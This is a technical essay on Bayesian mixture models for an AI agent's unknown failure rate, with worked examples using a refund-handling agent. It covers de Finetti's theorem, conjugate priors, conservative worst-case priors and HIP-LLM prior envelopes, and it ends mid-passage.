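# Mixture Models for an AI System's Unknown Failure Rate, and the Comparison with Uncertain Volatility in Option Pricing

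## Why a failure rate is treated as random

An AI system's failure rate is the probability that one use of the system, under stated conditions, ends in failure. Testers can't observe this rate directly, so they have to infer it from a usually small number of passes and failures. To account for the remaining uncertainty, a modeller can use a mixture model, which involves assigning probabilities to several possible failure rates, calculating a prediction under each one, and averaging the predictions. Engineers who assess safety-critical software use this method, as do some option pricers, for whom the unknown is volatility, the standard deviation of an asset's returns per unit of time.

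### Fifty passes out of fifty

Suppose a company tests an AI agent on 50 refund requests and it handles all of them correctly. Before deployment, a manager asks how likely the agent is to mishandle the next request, and how likely it is to mishandle at least one of the next 100. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes the next n tasks without a failure, so the manager is asking about n = 1 and n = 100.

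The obvious estimate is failures divided by tests, 0/50, or zero. That would make the answer to both questions "never", which nobody believes. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, points out that many modern systems do not fail during testing, and that it is then hard to estimate their probability of failure accurately with classical statistics. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a usual remedy in safety work, which is to treat the failure probability as a random variable, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 before testing, and to update that distribution with the test results. With f failures in n tests, the estimate is (f + 1)/(n + 2), here 1/52 or about 1.9%. This is more sensible than zero, but it assumes a pessimistic average failure rate of 50% before any testing. A single estimate is also not enough to answer the question about 100 uses.

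A *trial* is one use of the system that someone scores as a success or failure. For a language model, Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a trial might be a single response or a whole billing dispute over several turns, and that the assessor has to specify how a handover to a human counts. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that one trial fails. A *reliability level* is one possible value of p, such as 0.1% or 10%. The *mixing distribution* is the set of probabilities given to the reliability levels, and the *mixture* is the prediction averaged over the levels, weighted by those probabilities. A *plug-in prediction* instead uses one estimate of p, usually the mean, as if it were exact. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, make the same distinction between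 standard frequentist prediction, which plugs an estimate into the model, and Bayesian prediction, which averages over the possible models.

Two reliability levels are enough to show nearly everything. Say the assessor gives probability 0.9 to a failure rate of 0.1% (the agent is as good as it looks) and probability 0.1 to a failure rate of 10% (something is wrong with it). The mean failure rate is

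$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0109,$$

or 1.09%. The agent fails at 1.09% under neither level. Over nine tenths of the mean comes from the level that the assessor thinks unlikely.

The word "random" is slightly misleading because it suggests that the failure rate fluctuates. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026), a paper on probability in physics, gives the example of a computer program that outputs either 0 or 1. The program might compute the 10,000th binary digit of pi, which has only one possible value, or it might use a physical source of randomness. Someone who cannot see inside the program is uncertain in both cases and can use a probability in both. A failure rate may be like the digit of pi, fixed but unknown.

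### One distribution, three meanings

The numbers 0.9 and 0.1 can describe an assessor's ignorance about one fixed rate, real differences between tasks or users, or change over time. The mathematics does not indicate which of these applies.

If the uncertainty is ignorance, the agent has a single rate, and the assessor does not know which of the two it is. After 10,000 tests, the number of failures will be near either 10 or 1,000, so the assessor will know which rate the agent has. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 described what the assessor knew before testing and no longer apply after it.

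Now suppose that the agent's failure rates are already known. Nine in ten refund requests are routine, and the agent fails on one in a thousand of those. The other one in ten involves a foreign currency, and the agent fails on one in ten of those. The mixing distribution is the same as before. But 10,000 tests on ordinary traffic now produce about 109 failures (9 routine and 100 with foreign currency), and ten million tests would only estimate the overall rate of 1.09% more precisely. The next request would still have a 0.9 chance of being routine, and only looking at the request itself would show which failure rate applies.

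Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use a mixing distribution in this sense, to describe differences across tasks, "not uncertainty about the probability of one fixed task". In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that comes up with probability 0.75 and 80% of the time on a task that comes up with probability 0.25, so its average success rate is 35%. If the tasks came up with different probabilities, the distribution would change even though the agent had not. They add that repeated attempts at a benchmark's tasks can measure the agent's average success rate on those tasks to any desired precision without showing how it performs on other tasks.

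The failure rate also varies between users, because they bring different tasks. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. On those scores, a user with nine parts easier material to one part harder would see a failure rate of about 13%, and a user with the reverse mix about 41%. Small differences in phrasing can matter too. Zhao also cites Sclar and colleagues, who found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, between prompt formats with the same meaning. The experiment did not measure how often real users run into the bad formats.

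The failure rate can also change over time. Suppose that each day, independently, the provider's setup has a 10% chance of being faulty. A day of heavy testing would show whether it is faulty that day, and a year of heavy testing would show the average failure rate of 1.09%, but the user still wouldn't know whether the setup will be faulty tomorrow. This example is simplified, but real systems do change. Zhao lists model weights, system prompts, retrieval, filters, caching and routing among the things that can change without any action by the user, and cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in ChatGPT's behaviour between versions only months apart.

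All of these situations give the same 1.09% probability of failure on the next trial, but their predictions for 100 trials differ. If the assessor is ignorant of one fixed rate, all hundred uses run at that *shared rate*, so they tend to go well together or badly together. If each use brings a fresh request from a known mix, the uses fail independently, each with probability 1.09%, and the plug-in prediction is exactly right. With good days and bad days, only uses on the same day share a rate. To answer the manager's second question, the assessor therefore has to say what the mixing distribution describes. Real cases usually combine these situations, with the assessor ignorant of a rate that itself averages over a mix of tasks and drifts from month to month.

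Even plain ignorance can be reduced only by tests that bear on what is unknown. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions, A and B, and a hidden coin flip that fixes every answer in B and has no effect on A. A million observations from A leave the flip as uncertain as before, while a single observation from B reveals it. Similarly, if the refund agent's suspected fault affects only requests in Spanish, no test set in English, however large, can show whether the agent has it.

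### De Finetti's theorem

*La prévision* (1937), by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, gives the classic argument for why beliefs about a run of passes and failures should take the form of a mixture. The argument starts from the judgement that the outcomes are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so shuffling them leaves the probability of the sequence unchanged. With one failure in five trials, for example, a failure on the first trial is as probable as a failure on the last. This judgement is reasonable if the testers freeze the version, reset the agent between trials and draw the requests at random.

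De Finetti's theorem concerns sequences that could go on without limit. If such a sequence of passes and failures is exchangeable, it behaves like a mixture of constant-rate sequences. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give the exact statement. There is one and only one mixing distribution μ such that, for every n, any particular string of n outcomes with f failures has probability

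$$P(\text{string}) = \int_0^1 p^f (1-p)^{n-f}\, d\mu(p).$$

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the string when every trial fails with probability p, and the integral averages it over the possible values of p. With two reliability levels, the integral is a sum of two terms, weighted 0.9 and 0.1.

So an assessor who thinks the order of outcomes is irrelevant already reasons as if there were an unknown constant rate, even without mentioning one. This is a fact about how the assessor uses information. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with an urn of white and coloured balls. The theorem lets a person reason as if someone had drawn the urn's composition from a distribution, although no such draw took place and the composition is fixed but unknown.

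The condition "without limit" is necessary. If a grader compares two outputs and always fails the worse one, and either is equally likely to be worse, the order of the results carries no information. Yet no mixture reproduces this pattern, as Gavalakis and colleagues show for the same pair of outcomes. Two failures never occur, so the average of p² would have to be zero, which requires p = 0. Two passes never occur either, so the average of (1 − p)² would have to be zero, which requires p = 1. The discrepancy shrinks when the trials come from a longer exchangeable sequence. Gavalakis and colleagues review a bound by Diaconis and Freedman which implies, for pass/fail outcomes, that the probability of any event in k trials from an exchangeable sequence of n is within 2k/n of the probability some mixture gives. For 50 trials out of 10,000, the difference is at most one percentage point.

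The theorem guarantees that a mixing distribution exists, but *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) notes that it leaves the choice of distribution open.

The mixture model assumes that trials are independent once the failure rate p is fixed. Within one reliability level, a failure on one trial does not change the chance of failure on the next. Outcomes are still linked across the whole mixture, but only because the assessor learns about p from each one. A failure, for example, makes the bad level more believable. Many testing schemes assume this independence within a level without much discussion. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which covers test plans that certify a system if no failures occur, describes an equal failure probability on every run as the simple approach.

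Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, insist that it is a postulate, and they work out what happens when it is false. In the model they use, x is the failure rate and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n clean tests is then

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

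A system with a 5% failure rate passes 50 independent tests (λ = x) with probability 7.7%, so a clean record is fairly good evidence against that rate. With λ = 0.5, the probability rises to 26%. With λ = 1, it is 95%, because the first result repeats in every later test, and the 50 tests provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. A language model's failures can cluster in this way for many reasons, including conversation history, shared caches and a common server fault.

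Clustering of that sort also breaks exchangeability, because two failures side by side are then more probable than two failures far apart. This is a weak point of any appeal to de Finetti's theorem, which applies only if the tester judges that order doesn't matter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that rational beliefs should have this symmetry. A tester who sees 25 failures followed by 25 passes will reasonably suspect that somebody fixed something, and will predict differently than after the same 50 results in scrambled order. The tester's beliefs are then not a mixture of constant-rate sequences, and a model in which the failure rate changes over time would suit them better.

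### Jensen's inequality

Suppose the judgement about order holds and the trials share one unknown rate, p. For a single trial, the mixture, which averages over the possible values of p, gives the same prediction as plugging in the mean rate, which is easier to handle. The mixture and the plug-in prediction differ when the quantity being predicted is a curved function of p, and Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the difference. The function's average over the possible values of p is larger than its value at the mean rate if the function curves upward (it is *convex*), and smaller if it curves downward (it is *concave*).

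Two trials are enough to show both. Suppose the shared failure rate is 0 or 20% with equal probability, so the mean is 10%.

If the failure rate p is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, the probability that both trials fail is the average of 0 and 4%, which is 2%. Using the mean rate of 10% would give only 1%. The mixture gives a higher probability because p² is convex in p.

The probability that at least one of two trials fails is 1 − (1 − p)², which is concave in p. At the mean failure rate of 10%, this probability is 19%. Under the mixture, where the failure rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, it is the average of 0 and 36%, which is 18%.

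If a straight line joins the points on the curve for the two possible rates, the mixture prediction is the height of that line at the mean rate, and the plug-in prediction is the height of the curve there. The plug-in prediction is therefore lower than the mixture prediction when the curve is convex and higher when it is concave. In this example the gap is one percentage point in both cases, because for two trials it equals the variance of p. Both methods give an expected 0.2 failures. Uncertainty about a shared rate doesn't change that total, but it makes both double failures and pairs with no failures more likely.

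For the refund agent, the probability of at least one failure in the next 100 uses is 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the failure rate. This function is concave, so a manager who uses the mean rate for p will overstate the probability. The manager will also understate the chance that three given requests in a row all fail, because p³ is convex. Option pricing is similar in that the price of an option is a curved function of volatility.

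## Choosing the mixture and updating it on test results

The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the refund agent were an assumption. An assessor has to choose a mixing distribution, the *prior*, before testing, and then use the test results to update it to a *posterior*. The update is mostly arithmetic, but choosing the prior is harder because several reasonable-looking priors can fit the same clean test record and still give very different predictions.

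### Updating as reweighting

To update a finite mixture, the assessor multiplies the weight of each reliability level by the probability of the observed results at that level, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1. If level p_i has weight w_i, its new weight after f failures in n trials is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i^f(1-p_i)^{n-f}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^f(1-p_j)^{n-f}}.$$

The refund agent passed all 50 of its trials. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% passes all 50 with probability 0.999^50, about 0.951, and an agent with a failure rate of 10% does so with probability 0.9^50, about 0.0052. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior weights gives 0.856 and 0.000515, so the weight on the 10% level falls from 0.1 to about 0.0006. The mean failure rate falls from 1.09% to about 0.106%.

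The same update is easier to follow in odds. Each pass multiplies the odds on the bad level by 0.9/0.999, or about 0.90, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.001, or 100, so about 44 passes cancel one failure. If the refund agent fails its 51st trial, the weight on the bad level rises from 0.06% to 5.7%, and the mean failure rate rises to 0.66%.

All of this applies only when the weights describe uncertainty about one shared failure rate. Test results do not change the weights of a known mix of tasks.

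### Forms of the mixing distribution

A finite list of levels suits an assessor with a few definite hypotheses, such as "the release works as designed" and "the release has the caching bug". Its parameters are the levels and their weights, and the assessor can update the weights in a spreadsheet. But a level missing from the list has probability zero, and no test result can change that. Suppose the list contains only 0.1% and 10%, the refund agent's true failure rate is 1%, and 10,000 trials produce 100 failures. The update puts practically all the weight on 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate, because 100 failures would be even less likely at a rate of 10%.

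The *beta distribution* avoids this by covering every rate between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), where a and b are positive parameters, and its mean is a/(a + b). At a given rate p, the number of failures in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(f \text{ failures}) = \binom{n}{f} p^f (1-p)^{n-f}.$$

Multiplying this by the beta density gives another beta distribution, so the update only changes the two parameters:

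$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\to\; \text{Beta}(a+f,\; b+n-f), \qquad \text{posterior mean} = \frac{a+f}{a+b+n}.$$

The parameters a and b therefore act like counts of imaginary earlier failures and successes. With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform and the posterior mean is (f + 1)/(n + 2). *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, which presents the HIP-LLM method, treats the beta-binomial model as the standard starting point for a single domain of tasks and uses it as a baseline.

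Two priors with the same mean and variance can update differently. A beta distribution with a = 0.122 and b = 11.1 matches the refund agent's two-level prior on both, but after 50 clean trials its mean is 0.20%, nearly twice the two-level prior's 0.106%. The beta distribution also gives weight to rates such as 1% and 2%, and 50 clean trials are much weaker evidence against those rates than against 10%.

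Some systems have no natural count of trials. If an agent watches a server around the clock, the assessor can count failures per hour instead. Write λ for the expected number of failures per hour. At a given λ, the number of failures k in t hours follows a Poisson distribution, with probability e^(−λt)(λt)^k/k!. The matching prior is the *gamma distribution*, with density proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ) and mean a/b, and the update is

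$$\text{Gamma}(a,\,b) \;\to\; \text{Gamma}(a+k,\; b+t).$$

In the gamma prior, a is the number of imaginary failures and b is the number of imaginary hours. Suppose a = 2 and b = 100, and the agent then fails k = 3 times in t = 400 hours. The posterior mean is 5/500, or one failure per 100 hours. The probability of no failure in the next s hours is ((b + t)/(b + t + s))^(a+k). For s = 50, this is (500/550)^5, or 62%. Treating the failure rate as known and equal to the posterior mean would give 61%. When failures are rare, the gamma-Poisson form also approximates the beta-binomial one, with trials in place of hours.

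The assessor may instead want the failure rate to depend on things like language or task type. These effects add up more naturally on the scale of *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at a failure rate of 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about −6.9 at 0.1%. A normal distribution on the log-odds has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation. With a median failure rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds, it gives 95% probability to rates between about 0.05% and 16%. The mean rate is 2.6%, well above the median, because the distribution has a long upper tail. The update has no simple formula, but a computer can calculate it by reweighting a fine grid of values. Fifty trials without a failure lower the mean to about 0.76%. Multilevel regression models commonly use this form. According to the HIP-LLM paper, HiBayES, an earlier Bayesian method for evaluating language models,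 fits regressions of this general type.

None of these continuous distributions gives any probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. An assessor who thinks the system might be perfect can add some. If the added probability is π, and the remaining 1 − π follows some other prior, then after n clean trials the probability of perfection is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^n]},$$

where the average in the denominator runs over that other prior. One failure reduces it to zero for good. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, defend this kind of prior for safety-critical software. Careful development and formal proof aim at removing faults altogether, they argue, and in simple products they sometimes succeed. There is no comparable scientific basis for saying that a given set of precautions achieves a failure rate below, say, one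 in 10,000. A probability of perfection is also a floor under any long-run prediction. For a system that will face 10,000 independent demands, 90% confidence of no failure requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 or a 90% probability that the system has no faults at all.

### A thousand trials without a failure

Test failures indicate roughly where the failure rate lies, but a clean record indicates only that the rate is probably low, so the estimate of how low depends on the prior.

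Start with the uniform prior. Averaged over all rates from 0 to 1, the probability of n clean trials is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

By the same formula, the probability of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of m further successes after n:

$$P(m \text{ more successes} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

For m = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the probability that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2), which is also the posterior mean of p.

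Under a uniform prior, the mean failure rate after 1,000 clean trials is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, and the probability of 1,000 more successes is 1,001/2,001, or almost exactly 50%. Any long clean record has about the same chance of doubling in length. The plug-in prediction, which uses only the mean, is (1 − 1/1,002)^1000, or 36.8%. The mixture gives a higher probability because (1 − p)^1000 curves upward in p, which is the Jensen's inequality effect discussed earlier.

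Other priors give different answers, as the table below shows for six of them after the same 1,000 clean trials. The Jeffreys prior, which many textbooks describe as a neutral choice, is the beta distribution with a = b = 1/2.

| Prior | Mean rate before testing | Mean rate after 1,000 clean trials | Probability of 1,000 more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 0.1% and 10% | 1.09% | 0.100% | 36.8% |
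| Normal on log-odds, median 1%, standard deviation 1.5 | 2.6% | 0.112% | 43% |
| Uniform | 50% | 0.100% | 50.0% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.050% | 70.7% |
| Beta with a = 0.122, b = 11.1 | 1.09% | 0.012% | 91.9% |
| 10% at exactly zero, the rest uniform | 45% | 0.0009% | 99.6% |

The answers run from 37% to nearly 100%. For the beta priors, when n is large compared with a and b, the probability of m more successes is approximately (n/(n + m))^a, which is (1/2)^a when m = n, whatever the value of n. Priors with different values of a therefore disagree as much about the next million trials after a million clean ones as they do about the next thousand after a thousand. The exponent a describes how the prior spreads its probability among very small rates, and a clean record gives little information about that. For example, a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 and one with a rate of one in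 a million would both probably pass 1,000 trials.

The prior in the last row has a mean failure rate of 45%, yet it produces the most optimistic forecast. Its uniform part puts so much weight on high failure rates that a clean record looks close to impossible unless the system is perfect, so just 50 clean trials raise the probability of perfection from 10% to 85%. If the other 90% of the probability follows the refund agent's two-level prior instead, the same trials raise it only to 11.5%, because a system with a failure rate of 0.1% would usually pass them too. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that pessimism before testing can turn into optimism afterwards in this way. Assessors sometimes choose a uniform prior to be cautious, and in this case it has the opposite effect.

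### Worst-case priors

If a prediction depends this much on details of the prior that nobody can defend, the assessor can decline to state those details. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%", and then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic prediction. Strigini and Povyakalo justify requiring so little on the practical ground that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software, however, sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

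*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) takes its example from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's software-based protection system originally had to have a failure probability of no more than one in 10,000 per demand. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, and a review of the wider plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that people who were fairly confident the system met the original requirement could safely treat the weaker claim as true.

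To check this reasoning, suppose an expert is sure to degree 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y. Before any testing, the worst consistent prior puts probability 1 − x at y itself and the remaining x at a failure rate of 1. The mean is then

$$y(1-x) + x = x + y - xy.$$

This can never be smaller than x, however strong the claim y is. To safely claim a failure rate of one in 1,000, an expert who starts from a claim of one in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that stronger claim. Bishop and colleagues concede that the method has little practical use at this stage.

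Testing helps a great deal, because one successful trial rules out a failure rate of 1. The worst prior has to move its bad level somewhere less conspicuous. Bishop and colleagues prove that after n clean trials it still consists of just two points, and a short derivation shows why. Take some number c and ask whether a prior can make the posterior mean larger than c. It can if and only if the prior average of

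$$(p-c)(1-p)^n$$

is positive. Every bit of the prior's probability adds its own contribution to that average, so the worst prior places each bit at the rate where the expression is largest, within the range the expert's statement allows. The expression rises until p = (1 + nc)/(n + 1) and falls after that. This peak lies above c, and the worst-case mean c lies above y. So the probability that the expert assigned to rates up to y all goes to y, and the rest all goes to the peak. The partial belief divides the rates into two ranges, and each range contributes one point.

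For the refund agent, let y = 0.1% and x = 0.1. The earlier prior agreed with this belief but placed its bad level at 10%. After 50 clean trials, the most damaging bad level is about 2.1%. A system that bad passes 50 trials about a third of the time, so the clean record does not rule it out, and yet it still fails often enough to matter. The weight on it falls from 10% to 3.8%, and the posterior mean is

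$$\frac{0.9(0.999)^{50}(0.001) + 0.1(0.979)^{50}(0.021)}{0.9(0.999)^{50} + 0.1(0.979)^{50}} \approx 0.178\%.$$

The earlier answer was 0.106%. Setting the bad level at 10% made the agent seem safer after testing, although the choice looked pessimistic, because a 10% failure rate is easy to rule out.

An expert who starts out more confident gets a bound closer to the original claim. In one case from Bishop and colleagues, the expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.05%. The worst-case mean failure rate is 1.05% before testing, 0.0852% after 10 trials without a failure, 0.0573% after 50 and 0.0504% after 1,000.

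The worst prior also depends on the question. The bad level of 2.1% is worst for predicting the next request. For the manager's question about the next 100 requests, a formula from Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, gives a worst level of about 1.2%, at which the probability of no failures is at least 86.8%. Plugging the worst-case mean of 0.178% into (1 − p)^100 gives 83.7%. By Jensen's inequality that figure is still conservative, but it is lower than any prior consistent with the stated belief can produce. Bishop and colleagues also caution that a prior that is conservative for one measure may not be for another.

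The partial belief can also be about perfection. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who gives probability P to a failure rate of exactly zero and says nothing about how the rest is distributed. The worst prior again has two points, zero and some level q. If q were zero, the system could never fail. If q were 1, a single success would prove it perfect. The worst value is somewhere in between. Suppose the system has passed n trials and now faces n more, and write u for (1 − q)^n. The probability that it passes them all is

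$$\frac{P + (1-P)u^2}{P + (1-P)u}.$$

When P = 0.5, this has a minimum of 83%, at u = √2 − 1. When P = 0.9, the minimum is 97%. These minimums don't depend on the length of the test record, provided the future period is equally long. Over a longer future period the guarantee is weaker, and it approaches P as the period grows.

Researchers have applied these methods to self-driving cars, where serious accidents are so rare that demonstrating safety by testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) both find that knowledge from before the road tests can help substantially, but only if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety. Conservative inference keeps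 the assessor from accidentally assuming more than that prior knowledge supports.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

One objection is that nobody believes these priors. An expert who is 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.1% does not think it is exactly 0.1% or exactly 2.1%. Bishop and colleagues raise this objection themselves and point out that the worst-case mean can never fall below y, even after a billion clean trials, because the worst prior puts no probability below y. After that many trials, most experts would believe the rate is much lower.

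The extra caution also requires many more trials. Salako and Muhammad compare the number of clean trials needed to support the same claims under a uniform prior and under worst-case priors. The worst-case priors match the uniform prior only in the probabilities they assign to three ranges of failure rate: up to one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The uniform prior requires 4,602 trials, while the worst-case priors require between about 47,000 and 52,000, depending on how many future successes the claim covers. For a claim about the next 46 uses, one failure raises the requirement to 9,229 trials under the uniform prior and to 52,320 under the worst-case prior.

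If the assessor's partial belief is cruder and divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges, the worst-case probability of further success after any failure is zero, no matter how many successes were also observed. The worst prior puts all the lower range's probability on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the observed failure rules out, and moves the rest towards a rate of 1.

Salako and Muhammad reply that calling this result too conservative is misguided, since it follows from how little the assessor was prepared to assert. The partial statement describes the assessor's beliefs, and the two-point prior only shows the worst case consistent with that statement. An assessor who dislikes the result can assert more if the evidence supports it. As the stated ranges become finer, the worst-case prediction approaches the one from a fully specified prior.

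The expert can say more in two ways. One is to give a second, stricter bound, although Bishop and colleagues note that people are very poor at estimating probabilities this far into the tail. The other is to assign some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. In the case with 99% confidence in a bound of 0.05%, moving 10 percentage points of that confidence to zero lowers the worst-case mean after 100 clean trials from 0.0537% to 0.0484%, which is below the original bound. Moving 90 points lowers it to 0.0080%.

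The reply is logically sound, but whether it helps in practice depends on the system. Bishop and colleagues contrast a simple, partly verified program, which its makers may have got completely right, with one that is too complex to be correct but probably fails very rarely. A general-purpose language model is of the second kind, so its assessor will usually have to defend a stricter bound or run more tests. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* suggests that very conservative results can also be used to warn engineers and regulators when someone reaches a much more optimistic figure by looser reasoning. It seems fair to use the figure of 47,000 trials this way. It shows how much the figure of 4,602 depended on the shape of the uniform prior, though it does not prove that the software needs 47,000 trials.

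The method is less pessimistic than its name suggests because it takes the worst case only over priors. The calculations above still assume independent trials, realistic test cases and perfect scoring. If failures cluster in the way Salako and Zhao describe, the worst-case figure can be too optimistic.

### Sets of priors and what an envelope means

An assessor can also report the best case next to the worst, to show how much the choice of prior matters. Salako and Muhammad call this a question of robustness rather than conservatism. If the two cases are close, the assessor need not argue about which prior to use.

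The simplest version uses a set of beta priors whose parameters a and b can each be anything from 1 to 3. After 50 clean trials, the posterior mean ranges from 1/54 to 3/54, or from 1.9% to 5.6%. After 5,000 clean trials, it ranges from 0.02% to 0.06%. The range is much narrower, but its upper end is still three times its lower end, the same persistent disagreement as in the table of priors. The HIP-LLM paper applies this set of priors to a coin that gives 3 heads in 10 tosses. It prints a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the mean, but the priors it lists give 0.29 to 0.43.

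HIP-LLM divides a model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. The success probabilities of the subdomains within a domain come from one beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν. A larger ν means that these probabilities are more alike. Both parameters are uncertain, so μ has a beta prior with parameters a and b, and ν has a gamma prior with parameters c and d. Because the subdomains share μ and ν, test results in one affect the estimates for the others.

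The assessor gives a range for each of the four parameters. Someone who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 in reasoning, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations, would let a vary from 24 to 90 and b from 3 to 20. The software then tries many combinations, updates each on the same test results and reports the lowest and highest answers as an *envelope*. In the experiments, the ranges for a and b mainly affected the envelope's position, and those for c and d mainly affected its width.

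In *More Agents, More Reliable*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to systems of several cooperating agents. Their test case is extracting official hazard statements for chemicals. The version built on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had no failures in 70 runs on substances with several hazard statements, which gave a range of 0.03% to 2.6% for the posterior mean failure rate. It also had no failures in 20 runs on substances with a single statement, which gave a range of 0.11% to 7.6%. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, also had no failures in 20 runs on single-statement substances, but the upper end of its range was 13.7%. It had failed 30 of its 70 runs on the other substances, and those failures raised the upper end because the two groups share parameters.

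Each of these ranges is an envelope that shows how far the posterior *mean* moves as the prior changes, and it has no stated probability of containing the failure rate. Tunctürk and colleagues state that the envelope "is not a credible interval and does not include sampling uncertainty". A 90% credible interval contains the failure rate with probability 90% under one particular posterior. If the set contains only the uniform prior, the envelope after 50 clean trials is a single point, 1.9%, even though the posterior gives a 5% chance that the failure rate exceeds 5.7%.

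The HIP-LLM paper simulated 1,900 test results with a true success rate of 58.60%. Even with the correct mix of tasks, the envelope of posterior medians ran from 57.38% to 58.16% and missed the true value. The widest 90% interval across the set of priors, which includes the uncertainty from limited data, ran from 54.46% to 61.00% and contained it. A reader who mistook the envelope for an error bar would have thought the estimate about eight times as precise as it was.

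The upper end of an envelope is also not a worst case in the sense of conservative Bayesian inference. HIP-LLM's set contains only smooth priors of one type, with parameters inside stated ranges, and the software evaluates only a sample of them. The set therefore excludes a two-point prior whose bad level is at the most damaging value.

Linked trials are a problem for envelopes too. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine substances ten times each to every version of the agent and counted each run as a separate trial in the update. They acknowledge that this probably makes the envelopes too narrow. When they counted substances instead of runs, the GPT-5-mini version still had no failures, but its envelope across both kinds of substance widened from 0.05%–3.6% to 0.38%–33.5%.

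## From the mixture to predicted failures

An assessor can average predictions over either the prior or the posterior. Uncertainty about the failure rate can raise a prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the event. The refund agent before any testing is a good example because its two possible failure rates are far apart: 0.1% with probability 0.9 and 10% with probability 0.1, with a mean of 1.09%.

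The formulas require trials to be independent given the failure rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* makes this assumption only for tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory and tool use link outcomes in longer agent workflows. Each refund request here therefore starts a new session.

### The next use

At a fixed rate, one trial fails with probability p, so the prediction is the mean failure rate:

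$$P(\text{next trial fails}) = \mathbb{E}[p] = m.$$

Two assessors with the same mean for the failure rate assign the same probability of failure to the next request, even if one is certain of the rate and the other is very unsure of it.

The mean can depend almost entirely on the assessor's doubts. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a newly certified system such as an aircraft type. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the probability of catastrophic failure per flight is at most one in a billion, and that if this claim is wrong, the probability is still at most one in 1,000. The probability of catastrophic failure on the next flight is then at most about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. Nearly all of this bound comes from the 1% doubt, so a stricter claim held with the same confidence would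 barely lower it.

The same is true of the refund agent. Halving its good level to 0.05% lowers the mean only from 1.09% to 1.045%, while halving the probability of the bad level lowers the mean to about 0.6%.

### At least one failure

If n uses share one unknown rate, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}[(1-p)^n].$$

For the manager's 100 requests this is

$$1 - \left(0.9 \times 0.999^{100} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{100}\right) \approx 18.6\%.$$

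The plug-in prediction, 1 − (1 − 0.0109)^100, is 66.6%. This is the probability of at least one failure in 100 uses for an agent that fails about once in 92 uses, but the assessor assigns zero probability to that failure rate. A good agent fails at least once in 100 uses with probability 9.5%, and a bad one almost certainly does.

Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove that the plug-in prediction is the highest value any mixing distribution with the same mean can give. They also find the lowest:

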